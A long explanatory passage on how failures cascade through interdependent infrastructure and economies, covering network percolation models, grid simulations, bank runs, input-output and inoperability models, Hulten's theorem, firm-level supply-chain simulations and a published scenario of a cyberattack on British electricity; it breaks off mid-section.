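Power stations need communications for their control systems, and communications equipment needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, whose final version appeared in 2010, modelled this with two networks, A and B, in which every node needs one partner in the other network. The cascade goes as follows:

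1. Random faults remove some nodes from A, and their partners in B fail too.
2. Some of A's surviving nodes have lost their connection to its largest group. They stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. Those losses cut more nodes off from the largest group in B, whose partners in A then fail.
4. The damage passes back and forth until a round causes no new failures or no large group remains.

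Suppose both networks have random links, with an average of a links per node. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial faults and P the share still working at the end. Then:

- One network: P = p(1 − e^(−aP))
- Two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working core. In the interdependent case, the node needs such a link in each network, so the chance is squared.

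The square makes the collapse sudden. If a = 4 and the working core contains only 1% of the nodes, about 3.9% of nodes in a single network would have a link to it, so a core that small could survive. With two networks, only about 0.15% would have a link to it in both, and the core would collapse. A single network can therefore shrink gradually to nothing, whereas an interdependent pair has a minimum size below which it cannot function.

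The single network breaks up when p falls below 1/a, and the pair when p falls below 2.4554/a. With four links per node, random faults must remove 75% of a single network but only 39% of an interdependent one. Just before that point 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes a pair near this point as metastable, since very little more damage can bring it down. Albert and colleagues found that their random network broke up after losing 28% of its nodes to random faults, far below the 75% given by the formula for a single network, so they probably exaggerated how fragile such networks are.

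Hubs also give a network much less protection against random faults when it and another network depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and will fail if that node does. For a given average number of links, a network with more hubs must also have more poorly connected nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found that networks with unevenly distributed links were more fragile than even ones when paired, although they withstand random faults better when isolated.

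*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) recounts an explanation of the 2003 Italian blackout in which failures in the grid cut power to communication switches, and some substations then lost their control links and failed as well. The paper also stresses that real power and communication networks are not random. Geography, for instance, changes how they collapse. According to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023), the breakdown is gradual if all the links are short and can be abrupt if some are long. At intermediate link lengths, a small area of damage can spread through the whole system.

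### Rerouting and repair

When a power line fails, its current shifts at once to all the parallel paths, in proportions determined by physical laws rather than in the way these models assume. The next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated such failures for 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. When ten substations or other nodes were lost at random, the average blackout cut off 20% of demand. The average was 72% when the ten nodes carrying the most power were lost, and 5% when the ten carrying the least were lost.

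Hubs therefore matter in a physical model too. But a measure based only on the map, the share of generators each node could still reach, correlated at just 0.48 with blackout size. Many faults that barely changed the map caused very large blackouts, so a planner who relied on the map would miss some of the worst cases.

Connections can also stop a cascade. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, joined a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network and removed 5% of the nodes at random. They compared four sets of assumptions:

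- In a model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added connection between the networks made collapse more likely.
- If the communication equipment had reliable batteries, every added connection made the grid safer, because operators could see an overload and cut demand before the line failed.
- If communication nodes sometimes failed with the local power supply, connections still helped.
- If generators shut down as soon as their communication node failed, connections did harm.

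Korkali and colleagues consider the last case unrealistic, because engineers try to design such dependence out of the system. Their conclusion is convincing for accidents but weaker for attacks, because their simulations start with random faults and have a control system that always sends correct commands. Malware that took over the control system could use the same connections to cause overloads.

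The original model of interdependent networks also leaves out repair crews. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro and La Rocca, 2015) gives failed nodes next to the working core a certain probability of recovering in each round. Above a critical probability, the cascade halted and the system recovered completely, but below it the system still collapsed abruptly. *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing* (Stippinger and Kertész, 2013) instead lets new links form around the failed nodes, which could also suppress the cascade. Both models keep the chance of repair fixed, but in practice it falls as the damage grows and crews run short of what they need. Helbing concludes from this that people should stop a cascade at the very start, when it may not yet look threatening.

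### Tight coupling and services without substitutes

The time available for repair depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called coupling. In a tightly coupled system, operators cannot delay steps or change their order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay work and improvise with whatever is at hand.

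Perrow argued that serious accidents are nearly inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, describes a complex system in this sense as one in which no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. Extra safety equipment doesn't always help, because it adds complexity. Princeton University Press's summary of Perrow's book gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

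How tightly coupled a system is depends on where one draws its boundary. *Definitions and Taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and Outlier Events* (Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) includes the 2021 Suez Canal blockage among its examples of Perrow's accidents. The canal is tightly coupled because one stranded ship can stop all the others, but world shipping is much less so because ships had another route.

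This brings in the fourth way for a failure to become general, the loss of a service that users cannot replace in time. Any kind of fault can start it. The users' own need for the service carries the harm outwards, and it ends when they find a substitute or the service returns. Financial regulators test for this in advance. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board proposed three criteria for deciding whether an institution or market is systemically important:

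- **Size:** how much of the financial system's business it handles.
- **Interconnectedness:** how many other institutions would suffer losses if it failed.
- **Substitutability:** how easily others could take over its services.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, later added complexity and cross-border activity when it began scoring the largest banks, and it weights all five criteria equally. The substitutability criterion captures firms such as payment processors, which may be small but could take shops months to replace.

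These criteria rate institutions one at a time, so they can miss common-mode failure. A thousand small banks could each get a low score and still fail together because they use the same software. Newer rules focus more on the service itself. Pescaroli and colleagues report that the Basel Committee now expects banks to assume that disruption will happen and to keep critical operations going. The Bank of England requires firms to identify their important services and decide how much disruption each can tolerate in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

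### Loss of confidence

Confidence can fail without any physical link between the parties. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in sound loans. The bank is solvent, but if it has to sell the loans quickly at 70% of their value, it will have only $76.5 million, and the last depositors in the queue will get nothing. Each depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to go first, so the fear that the bank will fail can cause it to fail.

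A technical fault could start such a run. If an outage blocks withdrawals for a day, customers may suspect that the money has gone. News and rumour then spread the fear to customers of other banks, including some that have no dealings with the first. Deposit insurance can stop the run by removing the reason to hurry, and a central bank can stop it by lending to the banks against their sound loans.

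Stauffer and colleagues also argue that data breaches and cyberattacks can damage trust, making states and organisations less willing to work together, and that misinformation may add to this reluctance. They identify the loss of the world's ability to act collectively as a key route to escalation, because it undermines both preparation and response. Their historical example is the Cold War, when distrust held back work on shared problems such as nuclear proliferation. The example illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how much trust a cyberattack would destroy.

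### Traits of hazards that escalate

From their survey and the research literature, Stauffer and colleagues drew up ten traits that hazards with the potential for global catastrophe tend to share:

- They grow exponentially and propagate themselves.
- They affect several continents at once.
- They cause rapid, deadly cascades across many sectors.
- They change societies and economies irreversibly.
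- They overwhelm the usual capacity for response and recovery.
- They erode trust and cooperation.
- They are uncertain and complex.
- They cross borders, so governments share responsibility for them.
- They often originate in technology.
- They are often new, or a result of continuing development.

The list covers self-propagation, cascades and lost trust, but has no separate entry for common-mode failure. Some of the traits are also consequences. An official can see early that a worm is copying itself, but cannot know that it has overwhelmed the response until it has. Stauffer and colleagues inferred the traits from hazards that experts already considered capable of escalating, so readers cannot tell from the list how well the traits distinguish those hazards from others, such as flash floods, which also cause rapid, deadly cascades.

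The traits are more useful for finding what Stauffer and colleagues call "circuit-breaker" actions, which slow or halt a disaster's growth. For example, a disaster that grows exponentially needs early isolation, and one that overwhelms the response needs reserves outside the affected region.

### The Cambridge trigger matrix

Coburn and colleagues looked at escalation between types of catastrophe. Their example is the Japanese disaster of March 2011, in which an earthquake caused a tsunami and the tsunami caused a nuclear accident. For each pair of their threat categories, they scored the potential for one to set off the other:

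- **0:** the two are unrelated.
- **1:** the first cannot cause the second, but would make it harder to cope with.
- **2:** the first could contribute to causing the second.
- **3:** the first could trigger the second directly.
- **4:** the first could trigger another type of threat in its own category.

The scores for technological catastrophe, which includes cyber-catastrophe and infrastructure failure, are as follows.

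| Other category | Technological catastrophe as the trigger | Technological catastrophe as the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial shock | 2 | 1 |
| Trade dispute | 2 | 1 |
| Geopolitical conflict | 2 | 1 |
| Political violence | 2 | 3 |
| Natural catastrophe | 2 | 3 |
| Climatic catastrophe | 2 | 2 |
| Environmental catastrophe | 0 | 2 |
| Technological catastrophe | 4 | 4 |
| Disease outbreak | 1 | 2 |
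| Humanitarian crisis | 1 | 1 |
| Externality (threats from space) | 1 | 3 |

Technological catastrophe never scores 3 as a trigger for any category other than its own. It can contribute to a financial shock, but six other categories, including disease outbreaks and trade disputes, can trigger one directly. Technological catastrophe appears more often as a consequence, since political violence, natural catastrophes and threats from space can all cause it directly.

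These scores are qualitative judgements from 2013, and some look doubtful. Geopolitical conflict scores 1 as a trigger of technological catastrophe, which the matrix defines as no mechanism existing, although a government at war could release destructive malware. The matrix also strangely treats technological catastrophe as a possible contributor to natural catastrophe but as unconnected to environmental catastrophe. A single score covers events as different as a nuclear meltdown and a computer virus, so the matrix is more useful as a list of combinations to examine than as evidence about any one of them.

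### Slow vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues think research on human extinction pays too much attention to dramatic triggers. They treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and argue that slow, ordinary weaknesses could lead to the same end as a spectacular hazard, perhaps with greater likelihood. They call such outcomes "boring apocalypses". These weaknesses include missing institutions, distrust of the authorities, and security flaws that intelligence services know about and deliberately leave unfixed. If collapse can happen in many ways, preventing the most dramatic one may hardly change the overall chance of collapse.

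In the model of interdependent networks, a pair of networks with an average of four links per node survives until random faults remove 39% of the nodes. If years of cost-cutting reduce the average to 2.6 links, losing less than 6% of the nodes is enough to cause a collapse. Nothing visible happens while the links disappear, and an ordinary storm might eventually trigger the collapse. Because small shocks are much more common than large ones, lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of events that could pass it.

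However, Liu and colleagues offer a classification with examples and don't estimate probabilities. Multiplying three factors doesn't show which is largest, and they concede that vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. They also draw on studies of past civilisations, which show that small shocks can topple a weakened society, but those societies were regional and people elsewhere survived.

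Their case is stronger as practical advice, because spare capacity and varied suppliers also protect against unforeseen triggers. But a firm pays for spare capacity every year, while much of the benefit goes to other firms that depend on it. Helbing lists cutting such margins to save resources among the common causes of instability.

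## How models pass a shock from one sector to another

A model of connected networks can show how many nodes survive a fault, but insurers and finance ministries also need to know how much output the economy loses. Economists estimate this loss with models of who buys from whom. The simplest use only a table of purchases between industries, while the most detailed simulate a million firms day by day. Estimates for the same outage can differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how easily firms can replace a missing input.

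### Leontief's input-output table

An input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, shows how much each industry buys from every other industry in a year. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a technical coefficient, the amount of one product that goes into a dollar's worth of another. For example, $1 of goods might require 5 cents of digital services, and $1 of digital services might require 10 cents of goods.

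Total output has to cover what industries use up and what final buyers, such as households and governments, want:

x = Ax + f, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here x lists each industry's output and f lists final demands. A is the table of technical coefficients, and I is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in matrix multiplication.

The inverse adds up an endless series of orders. If households spend $100 million less on goods, goods producers order $5 million less in digital services. Digital firms then order $0.5 million less in goods, and so on. In total, output falls by about $105.5 million.

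The equation works well for a loss of demand, but an attack on a cloud provider causes a loss of supply. If an analyst enters the attack as a fall in demand for cloud services, the equation reduces orders for the provider's hardware and electricity but leaves the shops and hospitals that use the provider unaffected. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026), which models blocked shipping routes, separates the two effects. Lost orders spread only upstream, to suppliers, while a shortage of inputs spreads in both directions, because a factory that lacks one part sells less to its customers and buys less from its other suppliers.

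### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted Leontief's equation to infrastructure failures. The spread of information technology partly motivated this line of research. Haimes, Santos and colleagues describe it as a main reason critical industries increasingly depend on each other. According to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), Santos and Haimes later extended the model to economic losses from crises, such as the effect of the September 11 attacks on American air travel.

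The model measures inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that it cannot deliver:

q = A\*q + c\*

- **q** is the list of inoperabilities, one per sector, from 0 (normal) to 1 (complete failure).
- **c\*** is the direct hit, the share of each sector's output that the event removes before any effects from other sectors.
- **A\*** is the interdependency matrix. Its entry for sectors i and j is the inoperability that a complete failure of j would cause in i.

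A\*q is therefore the inoperability each sector takes on from the others. The solution is q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*. Multiplying each sector's inoperability by its planned output gives the loss in money.

Suppose an attack directly removes 20% of the capacity of digital services. Goods production depends on digital services with a coefficient of 0.4, and digital services depend on goods with a coefficient of 0.1. Then:

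- Digital services: q₁ = 0.2 + 0.1q₂
- Goods: q₂ = 0.4q₁

Substituting the second line into the first gives q₁ = 0.2/(1 − 0.04), or 20.8%, and q₂ is 8.3%. Following the damage round by round gives the same answer. Digital services lose 20%, so goods lose 8%. The shortage of goods raises the digital loss to 20.8%, which raises the goods loss to 8.32%, and later changes are tiny.

If digital services are 10% of the economy's output and goods are the other 90%, total output falls by 0.1 × 20.8% + 0.9 × 8.3%, or about 9.6%. The direct shock alone would have reduced it by 2%. If the outage lasted one week and firms never made up the lost work, the economy would lose about 0.18% of a year's output.

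Most of the 9.6% total loss comes from the goods sector, which is nine times as large as the sector under attack, so the result depends heavily on the coefficient of 0.4. Raising the coefficient to 0.8 gives inoperabilities of 21.7% in the attacked sector and 17.4% in the goods sector, and a total loss of about 17.8%.

### Sources of the coefficients

Analysts who use the model for whole economies usually calculate A\* from an input-output table. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), which deals with power cuts, gives the standard formulas:

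A\* = x̂⁻¹Ax̂ and c\* = x̂⁻¹Δx

Here x̂ is a matrix with each sector's output on its diagonal, and Δx is the fall in final demand. In this version each coefficient is the share of its output that sector i sells to sector j, so the model traces lost orders upstream, as Leontief's does. *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) argues that the model is a straightforward application of the standard one. The algebra supports this, since with these formulas q is Leontief's change in output divided by planned output.

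No input-output table could produce the 0.4 in the example. If digital services account for 10 units of output and goods for 90, goods producers cannot buy more than 10 units of digital services, which is 11% of the value of their own output. Using 0.11 instead of 0.4 cuts the total loss from 9.6% to about 4%.

The 0.4 makes sense only as a measure of how much losing the service reduces production, regardless of the service's price. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) uses this infrastructure version of the model, in which a coefficient represents how much one system's failure affects another. An analyst might estimate the coefficient from outage records, engineering tests or interviews with plant managers. It is the right quantity for modeling a cyberattack, but it is much harder to check than a table of purchases.

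Oosterhaven (2017) shows in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* that the model mainly covers the negative indirect effects of a disaster, which it tends to overestimate, and neglects most of the positive ones. For example, when a shop's card terminals fail, some of its customers go to a competitor, whose gain offsets part of the loss. Oosterhaven concludes that governments should not use the model to decide which industries to protect first.

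The model can also underestimate the loss when an input is essential. If goods producers needed digital services in fixed proportions and had no stocks or alternatives, a 20% shortage of digital services would cut goods output by 20%. The total loss would then be 20%, more than twice the figure in the example and five times the figure that could be justified from the input-output table.

### Hulten's theorem and inputs that are hard to replace

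Economists have a much simpler rule for the effect of a small shock. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, makes the effect on total output equal to the shock multiplied by the sector's sales as a share of GDP:

change in total output (%) = sales ÷ GDP × change in the sector's productivity (%)

If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by 0.04%. Sales include those to other firms, so the sales of all sectors add up to more than GDP. The calculation therefore accounts for supply chains without requiring data on who buys from whom.

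Hulten's theorem applies to efficient economies with competitive markets, and it is exact only for very small shocks. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that Walmart and electricity production each have sales equal to roughly 4% of American GDP. The theorem therefore implies that halving either would do the same harm, even though shoppers can go to another store while factories cannot run without power.

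The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily users can switch from a scarce product to others. At an elasticity of 1, users spend a constant share of their budget on the product as its price rises. Below 1, they spend a growing share, because they cannot do without it. At 0, they need it in fixed proportions. Baqaee and Farhi's simplest example is an economy whose sectors sell only to households and whose workers cannot change sectors. If a sector has 4% of sales and keeps a share s of its normal output, total output as a share of normal is:

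Y = [0.04 × s^((θ−1)/θ) + 0.96]^(θ/(θ−1))

where θ is the elasticity of substitution. This gives the following losses.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss if the sector's output falls 1% | Loss if it falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 29% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1% | 50% |

Hulten's rule works for the 1% shock in every case except strictly fixed proportions. The loss from the 50% shock could be anything from 2% to 50%, depending on a number that can't be worked out from sales figures. The losses grow because a scarce input becomes more expensive and takes up a larger share of spending, so each further cut does more damage than the one before.

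Baqaee and Farhi measured this effect for the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. They estimated the shock as a 13% shortfall in oil production relative to its trend. Multiplying the shock by the 1972 share, as in Hulten's rule, gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Multiplying it by the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%. They acknowledge that the size of the shock is debatable, but the ratio between the two estimates does not depend on it.

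They also built a model of 88 American industries. Oil and gas has roughly the same sales share as retail trade, but a large negative shock to oil and gas did considerably more damage. The model also produced occasional very bad years, even though positive and negative shocks were equally likely. Losses were larger when workers could not move between industries, the more realistic assumption for the first weeks of an outage.

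Hulten's rule tends to overstate the loss from a single firm's failure, because firms in the same industry can usually replace each other. If one payment company fails, others may be able to process its payments, but a flaw that stops all payment companies at once could cause a far larger loss than the rule predicts. This is a strong economic argument for treating common-mode failures separately from the failures of single firms.

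Baqaee and Farhi's model compares one equilibrium with another, so it does not show how an economy adjusts in the first month after a shock. It also leaves out investment and changes in how much people work, and it assumes that markets work efficiently. In related work on inefficient economies, Baqaee and Farhi found that the effects Hulten's theorem leaves out can matter even for small shocks.

### Uneven networks and ordinary fluctuations

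Economists long believed that shocks to single industries would cancel out. If n equally important industries have independent good and bad years, the standard deviation of total output is proportional to 1/√n, so with 10,000 industries it is a hundredth of what it would be with one.

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that shocks to individual industries may not average out if a few industries supply a large share of the others. In a star-shaped economy, where one industry supplies all the rest, a bad year in that industry affects every other, however many industries there are. Shocks do average out when industries are equally important as suppliers, even if the network looks fragile. For instance, a ring in which each industry depends entirely on one neighbour is about as stable in the long run as an economy where every industry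 buys from every other.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a productivity loss at a central supplier makes its customers less productive, then their customers, and so on. This differs from the fragility of networks that lose their hubs, because no industry disappears from the network. An industry can be central even with few customers, if those customers are major suppliers.

American input-output tables from 1972 to 2002 show that industries differed considerably in their influence as suppliers. The most influential direct suppliers included wholesale trade, real estate, electric power and steel. Advertising and banking joined the top five once Acemoglu and colleagues counted suppliers of suppliers. The tables predate cloud computing, and because they measure purchases, they would also understate the importance of a cheap service that many firms need.

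The researchers then made a rough calculation for an economy of 2,295 industries. They took 5.8% as the standard deviation of productivity in a typical industry, and compared two rates of averaging:

- With evenly matched industries, the standard deviation of total output is 5.8%/√2295, or about 0.1%.
- With the unevenness of the American network, it is 5.8%/2295^0.15, or about 1.8%.

The second result, 1.8%, is close to the actual figure for American GDP, which is about 2%. But it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the calculation uses only the rate at which shocks average out and sets the constant in front of it to 1. Acemoglu and colleagues call these calculations "merely suggestive".

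Their model also has an elasticity of substitution of 1, the special case in which Hulten's rule holds for shocks of any size. In the model, the network affects total output only by making some industries' sales larger. According to Baqaee and Farhi, two economies with identical sales but different networks can respond differently to large shocks. The 2012 result is therefore good evidence that local shocks can contribute to ordinary recessions, but much weaker evidence about disasters.

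### Prices, stocks and recovery

Computable general equilibrium models, which many governments use to study taxes and trade, add prices to the input-output table. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms use less of it or switch to something else. According to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), these models handle substitution and nonlinear effects that the inoperability model leaves out. Equilibrium models are better suited to shortages lasting months than to outages lasting days. During a two-day failure of card payments, prices can't adjust fast enough to restore the lost sales, so a model that assumes markets adjust smoothly will probably understate the loss.

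Stéphane Hallegatte's adaptive regional input-output model follows the economy through time instead. Firms draw down their stocks, run into bottlenecks and gradually recover. Hallegatte (2014), in *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, sorts supplies into three kinds:

- Essential supplies that firms cannot store, such as electricity and water. A shortage can paralyse the whole economy immediately.
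- Essential supplies that firms can store for a while, such as steel and chemicals. A shortage causes trouble only when the stocks run out.
- Supplies that production does not need in the short run. A shortage matters only after a long time, which makes imports an easy replacement.

Inventories make the length of an outage as important as its size. If a factory has 20 days' supply of a chemical, a 12-day interruption in deliveries does not affect production, but a 30-day interruption stops it for 10 days. Most digital services, like electricity, are hard to store. A shop cannot store next week's card authorisations, though it can keep a cash float as a backup, and a hospital can keep printed copies of its records.

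Hallegatte applied the model to Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana in 2005. Bottlenecks caused large losses of output during the first year, then disappeared, and losses were smaller for the rest of the reconstruction. A model without time would combine the two periods into one figure, so a government could not see from it that relieving bottlenecks helps mainly in the first year.

More realistic models require numbers that nobody knows precisely, such as how many days of stock each industry holds. *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories* (Hallegatte, 2012) found that the results for Hurricane Katrina were extremely sensitive to several of these numbers. Differences between firms in the same sector also increased the losses, an effect that sector averages hide. If half the firms hold 20 days of stock and half hold none, the average is 10 days, but half the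 sector stops on the first day.

### Simulations of individual firms

Simulating each firm separately avoids such averages. Hiroyasu Inoue and Yasuyuki Todo built the best-known model of this kind from records of which Japanese firms supply each other. *Lockdowns need geographic coordination because of propagation of economic effects* (2021), which used their model to study the pandemic, describes its daily steps:

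1. Each firm holds a stock of every supplier's product and tries to keep enough for a set number of days.
2. A disaster disables part of the production capacity of the firms it hits.
3. Each firm produces as much as its orders, its remaining capacity and its scarcest input allow.
4. A firm that cannot meet all its orders sends less to its customers. Their stocks shrink, and they may have to cut production in turn.

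A firm with plenty of steel but no microchips therefore stops, although chips may be a tiny part of its costs.

Inoue and Todo applied this model to the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) reports that their 2019 version covered nearly one million firms, and that the indirect losses were more than a hundred times the direct ones. The direct loss of production was about 100 billion yen. Firms outside the disaster area lost about 11 trillion yen, or 2.3% of Japan's GDP, through their supply chains.

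In an earlier version, *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes* (Inoue and Todo, 2018), the indirect damage reached the whole country in about two weeks. Inoue and Todo argue that models of whole sectors tend to understate losses because they miss the constraints between individual firms. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) also tested artificial shocks and found that the structure of the network affected how damage spread.

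The 2018 study then simulated a much larger earthquake, which seismologists expect along the Nankai Trough off southern Japan. Its direct damage was about 12 times that of the 2011 earthquake, but its indirect damage over a year was only about 4.5 times as large. Indirect damage probably saturates, because a firm that has already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more when a second runs out. The ratio of indirect to direct losses in one disaster is therefore a poor multiplier for another. Applying the hundredfold ratio from 2011 to a large cyberattack could give an estimated loss greater than the whole economy.

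The simulated loss for 2011, 2.3% of GDP, may also be too high. Inoue and Todo chose the model's parameters to reproduce Japan's industrial production after the earthquake, so the earthquake is not an independent test of the model. Carvalho and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it reduced Japan's GDP growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, a figure that *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* also reports. The two figures don't measure quite the same quantity, but the gap between them is wide.

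The evidence that shocks spread through supply chains is stronger than the evidence for the size of the total loss. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* describes a study of American subsidiaries of Japanese companies after the earthquake. The study estimated that the elasticity of substitution between imported and domestic inputs was close to zero, meaning the factories could hardly replace missing Japanese parts. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, some firms that the malware never reached lost business because their suppliers had stopped operating.

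Results also depend on how finely the data describe products. If a model counts all electronics as one input, a carmaker can replace a missing engine controller with a television. In *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024), a plant stops if it loses a necessary product, but having several suppliers of that product reduces the danger. Shocks spread further in networks of individual plants and products than in networks of firms and industries. In Inoue and Todo's 2025 work on Japan, as reported in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, the share of firms that became inactive rose from about 11% to 23% when the model defined inputs by product instead of by industry.

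Few countries have the data needed to trace a shock between firms. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler et al., 2023) notes that even national maps of supply links are typically unavailable to researchers, and that no global map exists. It cites an estimate that supply disruptions cost about 2% of world GDP in 2021, or $1.9 trillion. Without a global map, nobody could have predicted how those losses would spread from firm to firm.

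Researchers can partly get around this by reconstructing the missing links statistically. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) simulates a temporary outage in such a network, with one firm producing nothing for 12 of the 30 time steps and then resuming production. The two important results are the peak loss, which would worry a hospital planner more, and the cumulative loss, which would worry a finance ministry more. An outage that cuts output by 5% for two days has a higher peak loss than one that cuts it by 1% for 20 days, but only half the cumulative loss.

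### Digital services in economic models

Firm-level models can understate the damage from losing a digital service. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) distinguishes physical inputs from services for manufacturers, but assumes that when a service or trading company loses any input, its output falls only in proportion to the input's value. That assumption is reasonable for consultancy or cleaning, but a shop that spends 1% of its input budget on payment processing may lose most of its sales when the processor fails, while the model would reduce its output by only about 1%. An analyst studying cyberattacks therefore has to decide which services are essential, and that decision may affect the result more than anything else in the model.

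*C-SWIM* (2026) models a solar particle storm of a severity that occurs about once a century, and follows the damage from satellites to the services they provide and then to 13 sectors of the American economy. For each sector, it multiplies the fraction of each satellite service that is lost by the share of the sector's productivity that depends on that service, and adds up the results. For example, if 30% of a sector's productivity depends on satellite positioning and half of that service fails, the sector loses 15% of its productivity. If the sector normally adds $2 billion a day to GDP, the direct loss is $300 million a day.

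*C-SWIM* then uses a supply-driven version of the input-output table, which the economist Ambica Ghosh proposed in 1958. Unlike Leontief's equation, Ghosh's version passes losses in the direction needed here, from suppliers to customers. But it passes them on in proportion to the value of sales, so a missing $1 component removes about $1 from the next firm's output, even if the firm cannot finish a $30,000 car without it. The method therefore captures dependence on satellites well at the first step but poorly at later ones.

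The same approach would work for a cloud outage or a malware attack, with cloud services in place of satellite services. Estimating the dependence shares would be the hard part, since firms often discover which of their operations rely on a service only when it fails.

### Extreme shocks

The inoperability model gives an impossible result for a complete failure. If digital services in the earlier example directly lose 100% of their capacity, the equations put their inoperability at 104%. An analyst can cap the figure at 100%, but nothing in the model then justifies trusting its other results. For example, goods production would lose about 40% of its output, but that figure is scaled up from a coefficient probably estimated from much smaller outages.

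Fixed coefficients also overstate losses when firms have time to adapt. In the first hour of a cloud outage, warehouse staff can often keep working from lists they have already printed. By the third day they may not know what to send where. After three months, managers will have found another provider or gone back to paper. A realistic coefficient for goods production might be 0.1 in the first hour, 0.8 on the third day and 0.2 after three months. Using 0.8 for the whole period would greatly exaggerate the total loss, while using 0.1 would miss most of the loss around the third day.

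Models with flexible substitution have the opposite weakness and can understate losses. Suppose farming accounts for 1% of sales and loses 90% of its output. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.9% of total output. In Baqaee and Farhi's simplest example, the loss would be about 8% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 83% with an elasticity of 0.1. Nobody has measured how well people can replace food when 90% of it is gone, and these figures don't measure how many people would starve.

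The models also leave out panic. Customers in the simulations order what they need, but frightened customers hoard, which raises demand just as supply fails. Depositors may start a run on a bank that the original fault didn't affect. An analyst could add a surge in orders or withdrawals by hand, but would have to guess its size.

Political breakdown is harder to add because the models assume that institutions work, so that firms honour contracts, lorries cross borders and the police protect warehouses. A government that seizes fuel or bans food exports changes which firms can trade with each other, so the previous year's map of suppliers would no longer describe the economy.

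Finally, the models omit **permanent loss of skills**. In *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks*, the failed firm returns to full capacity on the day its outage ends. This is a reasonable simplification for a software fault, but not for a disaster that kills or displaces the people who know how to run the machines. A chip factory that has lost its engineers may need years to regain its old output, even after its power and suppliers return.

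## How scenario studies estimate lost output

Insurers and governments usually estimate the cost of a disaster by modelling one specific scenario. A scenario study specifies the event, the assets it affects and the length of the outage. It then converts these into shocks to the economy and compares the result with a forecast in which the disaster doesn't happen.

### A cyberattack on British electricity

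*Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016) sets out each stage of such a calculation. In the scenario, a hostile state recruits a disgruntled employee of a contractor, who spends six months hiding rogue devices in electricity substations in the south and east of England. One winter, the attackers use the devices to switch off groups of substations in turn. Engineers restore the power within hours, but it keeps failing because nobody realises that the failures are an attack.

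The researchers went from this story to a loss in seven steps:

1. They ranked substations by the number of customers served and chose the top 20, 30 or 40 in each of three regions. They added five that supply major ports, airports and stations, for a total of 65, 95 or 125.
2. They assumed that the attacks last 3, 6 or 12 weeks, with the power off for half of that time.
3. They traced which other services rely on those substations. In the mildest variant, 8.9 million customers lose electricity and 7.9 million lose water, and the blackouts disrupt 850,000 rail journeys a day.
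4. They estimated each sector's direct loss from the value it normally adds per unit of electricity. This is about £19 per kilowatt-hour in finance but only £1.20 in manufacturing.
5. They used Ghosh's supply-driven input-output table to estimate the indirect losses along supply chains.
6. They entered national shocks to labour productivity, consumption, trade, tourism and confidence into a model of the world economy from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.
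7. They subtracted the model's output from a forecast without the attack and added up the differences over five years.

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies calls the result of the last step GDP@Risk:

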